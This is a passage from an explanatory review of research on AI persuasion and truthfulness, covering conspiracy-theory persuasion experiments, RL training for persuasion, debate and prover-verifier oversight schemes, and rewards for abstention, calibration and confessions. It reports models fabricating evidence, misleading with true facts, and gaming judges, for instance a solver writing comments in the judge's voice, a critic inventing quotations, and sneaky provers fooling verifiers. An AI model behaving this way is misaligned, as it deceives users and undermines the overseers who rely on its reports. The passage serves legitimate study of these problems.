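Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the model arguing for the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. The instruction reduced the model's success in promoting the theories by about two-thirds but had no significant effect on its success in debunking them. The loss of persuasiveness was therefore almost entirely in arguments for conclusions that were usually false.

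Part of the reduction came from the model not following instructions. With the accuracy instruction, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often began by presenting facts and ended up arguing the other side, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these cases. In the remaining conversations, it did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's. By a rough calculation, the failures to comply and the weaker effect each account for about half of the total reduction. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failures to comply.

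Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average when the model was told to be accurate. Most of its claims were true even before this instruction, and conversations with unusually accurate claims still increased belief. The model seems to have misled people with true statements, as the assistants in the simulated shop did, for example by mentioning suspicious facts without the context that explains them.

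These results also depend on the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. GPT-4o reduced its false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% when asked to, so it already had much of the necessary information and had been using false evidence because nothing in its instructions discouraged it. An instruction would help less on subjects where the model's information is wrong.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models with their developers' standard safeguards, and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

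| Model | Belief after arguments for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Among the three models that usually argued for the theories, the one that made the fewest false claims increased belief at least as much as the others. This is weak evidence that false claims are not especially persuasive, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, so belief fell. OpenAI's safeguards had much the same effect as the researchers' accuracy instruction, even when the prompt allowed lying.

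The false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, another conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, people misled by a model will rarely get such a correction right away, and there would be fewer false claims to rebut if the model had misled them with true ones.

### Rewarding belief change with RL

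RL can make initially rare replies common, while prompts and selection can only bring out replies that a model is already reasonably likely to write. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers used RL to train Qwen3 models of two sizes to shift the belief of a receiver whose profile was either neutral or stubborn. The reward depended only on the outcome of the conversation. Training increased the shift in belief for both profiles and both model sizes.

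Training also increased fabrication. In the Old Bailey test set, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game against stubborn receivers to more than six after 100 training steps. The number also rose substantially in the house-showing and nutrition tests, where it more than doubled for the 8-billion-parameter model. After 100 steps, the rate of using false information was nearly 1 for models trained against stubborn receivers, compared with 0.73 for those trained against neutral ones.

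This is the most direct evidence so far that RL finetuning for persuasion can damage truthfulness. A sixfold increase in fabricated claims is much larger than the loss of accuracy from selection in the political conversations, but the models, tasks and measures all differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to RL. The number of fabricated claims would also rise if the models made more claims of every kind. That would fit the information-density explanation, in which models are rewarded for supplying more evidence, which also produces more errors.

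Alternatively, fabrication itself may have worked on these receivers. The trained models also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief". Few people would find this sentence persuasive, which suggests that the models were partly learning what persuaded these particular receivers. If so, some of the fabrication may also have been specific to them, and RL with human listeners could produce a different mix of tactics. That mix would not necessarily be more truthful, since people in the other experiments responded to true and false claims in much the same way.

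Training a model like this does not require the resources of a large company. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights using GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Each training step uses 64 simulated conversations, four for each of 16 scenarios. The training includes a KL penalty and adds a reward derived from elicited beliefs to the reward for the final outcome.

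An instruction to stay accurate may not be enough to counter a reward for persuasion. Such an instruction worked well when Costello and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o, which had not been trained for persuasion. But El and Zou found that models optimised to win customers and voters became more deceptive even when explicitly told to remain truthful. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the instruction had to counteract only another instruction, whereas during persuasion training it has to counteract a reward that keeps reinforcing whatever changes the listener's mind. A model loses no reward by ignoring the instruction unless the reward also includes a check on the facts.

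## Can rewarding persuasion serve the truth?

In the political conversations, false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, but nobody pointed out the model's errors. An opponent who gains by exposing errors, or a checker that has learned to spot them, could make false claims count against the model, which might then have to be right to convince the judge.

### Debate and consultancy

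In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI researchers proposed training models through a game.

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns arguing.
4. A judge, who may know much less than the models, reads the arguments and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

After training, a developer can stop at the second step and use the model's answer. The debate is meant to spare the judge from settling the whole question. In OpenAI's example, a model recommends Alaska as the best place for a holiday, which a person can hardly verify. A rival could narrow the dispute to a simple fact the judge could check, such as whether the hotel is open that month.

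In most experiments, researchers change the second step by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They then measure how often the judge picks the correct answer. They compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. No one argues the other side, though in some versions the judge can question the model.

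Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability t when it is true and f when it is false. The judge's accuracy is then

accuracy = 1/2 + (t − f) / 2.

When half the answers are true, a judge who accepts 95% of true answers (t) and 85% of false ones (f) is right only 55% of the time. A consultant that becomes more convincing, raising t and f by the same amount, doesn't change the judge's accuracy, which depends only on the gap t − f. If an assistant chose its own answers and earned a reward of 1 whenever the judge accepted one, t − f would also be the average reward it gained by replacing a false answer with a true one. Rewarding persuasion therefore favours truth on average while the gap is positive. The argument for debate is that adding an opponent widens the gap.

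That case rests on the 2018 proposal's central assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the assumption fails, the reward goes to the better liar, and more training makes the judge's verdicts worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes one way this could happen. A dishonest debater makes an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that the opponent cannot efficiently locate. If a false proof has a thousand steps and one error, an opponent who can only guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of challenging the right step, so the judge can't assume that an unrefuted argument is true.

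### Choosing more persuasive arguments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only the question, the arguments and any quotations in them. Software marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only the marked ones.

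The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without changing their weights. In best-of-n, a debater wrote several versions of a speech, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. In critique-and-refinement, another model criticised a draft, and the debater revised it using the most helpful criticism. Best-of-n worked better. Neither method used the answer key, since the only goal was to win the judge's approval.

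With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions of each speech, judges reached the following accuracy.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

By the formula above, 54% accuracy in consultancy means the language model accepted true answers only 8 percentage points more often than false ones. In debate, the true side won 76% of the time and the false side 24%, a gap of 52 points.

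More persuasive models led the judge to more accurate verdicts when they debated an opponent, but to less accurate ones when they argued alone as consultants. The same conditioning method, best-of-n on a persuasiveness score, produced both results. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers, because earlier training had made them poor at defending those and already good at defending correct ones.

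The verified quotations were essential. Without them, Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. Even with them, human judges sometimes chose the wrong answer, most often because the debater on the correct side had picked poor quotations.

### Training models to win debates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) finetuned Llama 3 8B to win debates more often. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side of a QuALITY question. The debate was then played to its end from each speech, and a variant of DPO made the model more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo finetuned to be less agreeable, because the original sided with consultants 72% of the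 time even before the consultants were trained in consultancy.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training used no answer key. Consultants also became more convincing, and the judge accepted 50% of their answers, up from 36%. But the judge became no better at telling true answers from false ones.

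After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which could help a judge, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success also carried over much better than the consultants' to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on the judge they trained against.

But most of the gain from debate seems to have come from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers, rather than from refutation, which the theory relies on. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% with debate. When Arnesen and colleagues showed it two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, it was right 75% of the time, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate, when the debaters had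 no chance to reply, as after two.

### The judge's accuracy and the debater's truthfulness

Debate training can make the judge more accurate without making the debater more truthful. Arnesen and colleagues always compared two speeches for the same answer, so the model never earned a reward for choosing the true one. It learned to argue better for whichever side it was assigned, and half the time that side was false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which may give honest debaters some advantage. But a model assigned the other side still has to argue against what it believes.

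A developer could use the judge's verdicts to train a separate assistant. But at 76% accuracy, about a quarter of those verdicts would reward a false answer that had survived an opponent's criticism.

Consultancy is also an imperfect model of an assistant, because an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer and may choose the true one far more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark for debate when the consultant cannot choose its answer. Khan and colleagues' results show that persuasion without an opponent can mislead a judge, but not how often a real assistant would argue for a false answer.

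### Recent tests with human judges

Debate often has to overcome opinions that people already hold. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about 7 points. When a lone consultant argued against what the judge already believed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

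*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed the hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic, and each person judged a single debate or consultancy.

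Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Only the rise was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not clearly above chance. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged these debates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. Some of the rise could also have come from people who started out wrong and became unsure, since random answers would move a group from 41% towards 50%. In a larger sample that also included people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% were right, which is more clearly above chance. Among the judgments made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right.

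Results for language models as judges were worse. After the judges read the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance) and a small Gemma model's fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions, so there were few wrong answers for a good argument to correct and many right ones that a misleading argument could overturn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a similar limit when a judge uses a critic's arguments to score answers. Without further training of the models, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

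A debater can also win by exploiting the way people reason. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers collected 196 written explanations from judges of debates in which one side used an argument designed to trigger a cognitive bias. The judges had sided with that debater 62% of the time. Judges who reasoned in certain ways were more accurate, but no way of reasoning protected them from the bias. The 62% measures influence, not errors, but rewarding a model for winning would encourage it to use such arguments whether its side was right or wrong.

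### A critic for the assistant's own answers

To find out whether an opponent makes an assistant more truthful, researchers have to let the model choose its answers and then grade them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this with competition-style mathematics problems. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution as the solver and a short attack on it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

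They compared this with training in which the solver faced the judge alone, and with training on the answer key itself.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The solver started out slightly less accurate than the judge, whose accuracy was about 67%, so rewarding it for convincing the judge initially made it more accurate, even without a critic. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

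With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point difference in the table, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably train past that point.

The critic itself did not become a reliable source of truth. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques that the judge found persuasive. With limits of up to 150 words, the solver remained accurate, but the critic gradually stopped conceding that solutions were correct, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct ones. The reward had again outweighed an instruction. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level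 reached with the stronger judge.

The solver can become more accurate despite a dishonest critic if the critic's attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones, which keeps t − f positive even if many of the attacks are false. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which a critic also learned to exploit the judge but the solver's accuracy increased.

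This is the closest of the debate experiments to a single assistant, because the researchers measured the accuracy of answers the model chose itself. It supports the claim that training against a critic can produce more correct answers to problems with a checkable solution. But the solver and the critic were the same network with different prompts, so the training that improved its mathematics also taught it to bluff. Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and they leave open whether such training affects deception in other settings and whether it works for questions with no objective answer. About a quarter of the trained solver's answers were still wrong, and a person who used it without the critic might find those errors harder to spot.

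### Training the checker as well

Kenton and colleagues did not train the judge in their experiment. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained its judge alongside the model being checked. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

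In each round, the verifier first learned from problems with known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers then used RL to finetune the prover in two roles, *helpful* and *sneaky*, which they selected with a prompt. Both roles earned a high reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be incorrect. The next round's verifier also learned from these solutions, including the sneaky ones.

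Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors the verifier would accept, and the helpful prover solved more problems correctly. The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used no human ratings. In a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors.

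A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved the most problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model, with solutions that were just as easy to check, but it solved fewer than the prover rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

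The helpful prover's reward included correctness, so its success doesn't show that rewarding persuasion alone serves the truth. Another experiment in the paper tested this more directly by rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added examples of its correct and incorrect solutions to the next verifier's training. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that low with each round, and against some verifiers it eventually stopped doing so within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Persuading the verifier had come to require correct answers more often, but only because the verifier had learned from an answer key which of the earlier convincing solutions were wrong. In another pilot study with design flaws, people became no better at judging the solutions from this training.

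The verifier's size also mattered. In the main experiments, training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

They also suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another explained the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a *translator* to rewrite its solutions in a form a verifier can check. The researchers report clearer solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leave large-scale tests with human readers to future work. Such tests would need to include the solver's wrong answers, since a clearer explanation of an error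 could expose the error or make it more convincing.

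## Can RL finetuning raise truthfulness, and what does it cost?

A developer with an answer key or a reliable fact-checker can reward a model for being correct instead of for convincing a judge. Researchers have used such rewards to make models state far fewer falsehoods. But rewarding only correct answers can also lead to more false ones, because the model never gains by answering "I don't know". Models usually give fewer correct answers when the reward encourages this reply, and other factuality training has made responses less detailed.

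### When guessing pays

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose best guess has a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. Now suppose a wrong answer costs a point and abstaining still scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

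p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above 50%. The 20% guess loses 0.6 points.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain why finetuned models still *hallucinate*, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with made-up content. Developers who compare their models on such tests will tend to favour the ones that guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

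The errors start in pretraining. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it can only learn the date from the text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. A model that always abstained would make no errors, so finetuning can reduce them by teaching a model when to abstain. However, most benchmarks give no points for abstaining.

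Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula) and 9 points at 90%. Stating the threshold would let the same model answer freely in a quiz and cautiously about a drug dose. The proposal still depends on the model having a usable estimate of p, which the arithmetic alone cannot show.

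### Training a model to decline

*TruthRL* used the reward with a threshold of 50%, which is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, it also ran RL with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". It trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets (NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). It ran every experiment with and without retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

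The training algorithm was GRPO, which compares the rewards for several answers to the same question. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

If a group has one abstention and three attempted answers, two of them wrong, the average reward is −0.25. The abstention scores 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. If two of the attempts are right instead, the average is +0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions in advance. Under the two-valued reward, an abstention always scores the same as a wrong answer.

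The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last column gives truthfulness.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | True, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Supervised finetuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| RL, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| RL, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

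The paper's headline result is a fall in hallucinations from 43.5% before training to 19.4% after training with the three-valued reward. Compared with ordinary RL, the three-valued reward halved the wrong answers but lowered correct answers by 3.7 percentage points, so the model avoided about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost. The paper's own "truthfulness score", which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 5.3 before training, 20.8 after ordinary RL and 37.2 with the three-valued reward.

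Without retrieved documents, the model had to rely on memory and abstained much more. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama trained with the three-valued reward declined to answer 48.5% of the questions, and 60% of the answers it gave were true, up from 38% before training. Compared with ordinary RL, the loss of correct answers was greatest on MuSiQue, where questions require several facts. The model answered 16.4% of these questions correctly after ordinary RL but only 8.2% after training with the three-valued reward, though its wrong answers also fell from 83.6% to 16.0%.

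Ordinary RL did not make the models' answers less reliable on average. It increased the number of wrong answers in three of the four cases (two models, each with and without documents), but among the questions the models answered, the share of true answers either rose or stayed within about a percentage point of its starting level. The extra wrong answers came mainly from questions that the model would have declined to answer before RL.

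A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points and the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 > *a*. The experiments on CRAG used three values of *a*.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
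| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. The next increase cut wrong answers by 3.6 points but correct answers by 6.1. That may still be worthwhile when a false answer does much more harm than a missing one.

When the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained, it was mostly on questions it could not answer. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the remaining 15.5% wrong, while a model trained with ordinary RL gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. The model trained with the three-valued reward also kept answering school mathematics problems, which it had not trained on, and its accuracy on them rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. A supervised method that labels unknown training questions with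 "I don't know" instead led the same starting model to decline 91.3% of the mathematics problems. That model had apparently learned to decline largely regardless of what it could solve.

### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer, so any definite reply is a mistake. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how models respond to such questions after RL that rewards only correct answers. They used PPO to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

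The researchers used another language model, o3-mini, to make problems unanswerable by removing or blurring a necessary fact. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive positive integers after one has been erased, and asks which number is missing. The problem omits the starting number, so it has many possible solutions. A model trained on ordinary problems assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

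All four models declined fewer unanswerable questions after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The "more than 80%" drop in the paper's abstract is a relative decrease, not 80 percentage points. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) examines the same problem in released models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. But several of the reasoning models it covers were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

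Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, it rose from 9% to 99%, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90% to 85% on a school-level test and from 57% to 50% on a small competition test, and did not change on a third test. The smallest model hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

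The 99% figure may be less impressive than it looks, because the answerable questions in the tests were all mathematical. The results don't show whether the model would also decline factual questions that it could answer. Some of the training problems were also mislabelled. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had failed, and some of those problems could still be solved.

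This reward also doesn't train a model to say "I don't know" when it can't solve an answerable problem, because that response earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Declining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the problem is more likely to have no answer than the model's answer is to be correct. If a model assigns zero probability to a problem having no answer and has a 20% chance of solving it, guessing still earns more on average under this reward, whereas the three-valued reward discourages it.

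### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. A user who needs 90% certainty can then ignore answers rated below that, while other users can still see them.

The reward has to make it worthwhile to state an accurate number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

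c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the *Brier score*, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A correct answer stated with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. Its average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² penalizes misstating the probability and is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while 90% earns 0.27. A stated confidence of 30% also earns 0.27, because understating the probability is penalized as much as overstating it by the same amount.

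With an honest q, the model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Combining correctness with a logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, would not guarantee this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer the model knew was wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem.

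They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. Each question required two particular paragraphs to answer, but in two-thirds of the examples they had removed one or both. The table gives the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0.37 means 37 percentage points. The last two columns are averages over six other tests.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Confidence gap | Accuracy, other tests | Confidence gap, other tests |
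|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, accuracy and the gap add up to 100% on both sets of tests, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty about every answer. The gap on HotpotQA narrowed during this training only because more answers were right. On the other tests, accuracy barely changed and the gap widened.

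The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. Its main drawback was longer output, because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty and used an average of 249 tokens per question instead of 92. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and the gap rose to 0.09, still far smaller than with the ordinary reward.

The reward made the model's stated confidence more accurate but did not reduce the number of wrong answers, and about 38% of its answers on HotpotQA were still wrong. Confidence became more accurate on unfamiliar material too, but by a smaller amount, and was still off by 21 points on average. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers and stated high confidence in each.

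### When the reward model can't check a claim

Developers may use a reward model to estimate how factual a biography or plot summary is, instead of checking every claim during training. But a reward model lacks information about some subjects. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) investigates how reward models and the language models being finetuned respond to unfamiliar subjects.

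They hypothesize that, on unfamiliar questions, a finetuned model falls back on a blind guess, the response that would have scored best on average across the unfamiliar examples in its training. They first tested this with supervised finetuning on four-option questions. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved closer to an even split between B and C, whatever the questions were about.

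The same applied to "I don't know" answers. When the training labels said "I don't know" only on unfamiliar questions, the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar test questions. When the researchers put the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on questions it could and could not answer.

In the RL experiments, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. For a model that also lost 3 points for abstaining, guessing was the better choice, and it guessed more as questions became less familiar, while a model with no penalty for abstaining abstained more. Both models still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

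A reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims depend on its training in the same way. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly have high scores, it will give high scores to claims it cannot judge. RL finetuning then rewards the language model for inventing details. A reward model that errs towards low scores is safer, because the language model gets a higher reward by leaving out doubtful details.

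Kang and colleagues trained two reward models on texts scored by an automated fact-checker, which added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one. They built the cautious model from Llama-2-7B and trained it on texts that Llama-2-7B had written. Those texts were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the examples on those subjects mostly had low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could include true statements that Llama-2-7B couldn't identify as true.

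The standard reward model gave far too high scores to texts on unfamiliar subjects, while the cautious one did not. After RL finetuning on biographies and plot summaries, the language model trained with the cautious reward stated far fewer false facts than the one trained with the standard reward, and about as many true ones. It also stated at least as many true facts as a model with only supervised finetuning.

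The model trained with the cautious reward became vaguer on little-known subjects. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, it wrote only that the story is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. The supervised model named a town, two sisters and the actresses who played them, but got some of these details wrong. The same fact-checking system labelled the training texts and graded the final results, so some of the measured gain in truthfulness may reflect that system's mistakes.

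### Detail and quality in longer answers

Any reward that counts only errors risks encouraging vague answers, because a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. If each claim in a text has an independent 95% chance of being true, a text with 10 claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measures how finetuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct affects accuracy, detail and overall quality. Supervised finetuning raised the share of true claims by 10.9 percentage points but cut detail by more than a quarter. Overall quality also dropped among the methods that learned from a fixed set of examples, with answers preferred to the starting model's only 37.8% of the time.

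Adding GRPO with a reward that combined several goals, including factual precision and detail, brought the share of true claims to 68.1%, 23.1 points above the starting model. Detail increased by 23%, and the answers won 54.4% of comparisons with the starting model's. So improving factual precision doesn't have to reduce detail, and the balance depends on how much weight the reward gives each goal.

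A simpler reward can also work. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a model to check each response against retrieved documents and penalised any response that contained incorrect content, however long or well written. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% in long answers and from 60.6% to 27.6% in short ones. A graded reward reduced these rates by about 21 and 18 points respectively, but its scores were sensitive to style and to the checker's errors. The simpler reward gives the model an incentive to write less, but the paper reports that responses kept their general quality. The training included a KL penalty, which would have limited any decline.

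Preference training can raise factuality too if its labels account for truth. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, changed the preference pairs used for DPO. If the preferred answer was less factual than the rejected one, they swapped the labels. They also gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. In tests on seven open models, these changes reduced hallucinations compared with both the starting models and ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.

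Win rates measure approval, which is a poor guide to whether people would believe the answers. The main experiments by Shi, Damani, Kang and their colleagues, like those in *TruthRL*, measured correctness, abstention or confidence, but not whether readers changed their beliefs. In the political conversations described earlier, models that made more claims were more persuasive, so training a model to omit doubtful claims might make it less persuasive, while training it to add supported detail could make it more persuasive.

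### A separate reward for admitting faults

The rewards so far all apply to the answer itself, where truth may compete with style, helpfulness and other goals. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, it is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed and report whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores this *confession* for accuracy and completeness. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so there is no penalty for admitting a fault.

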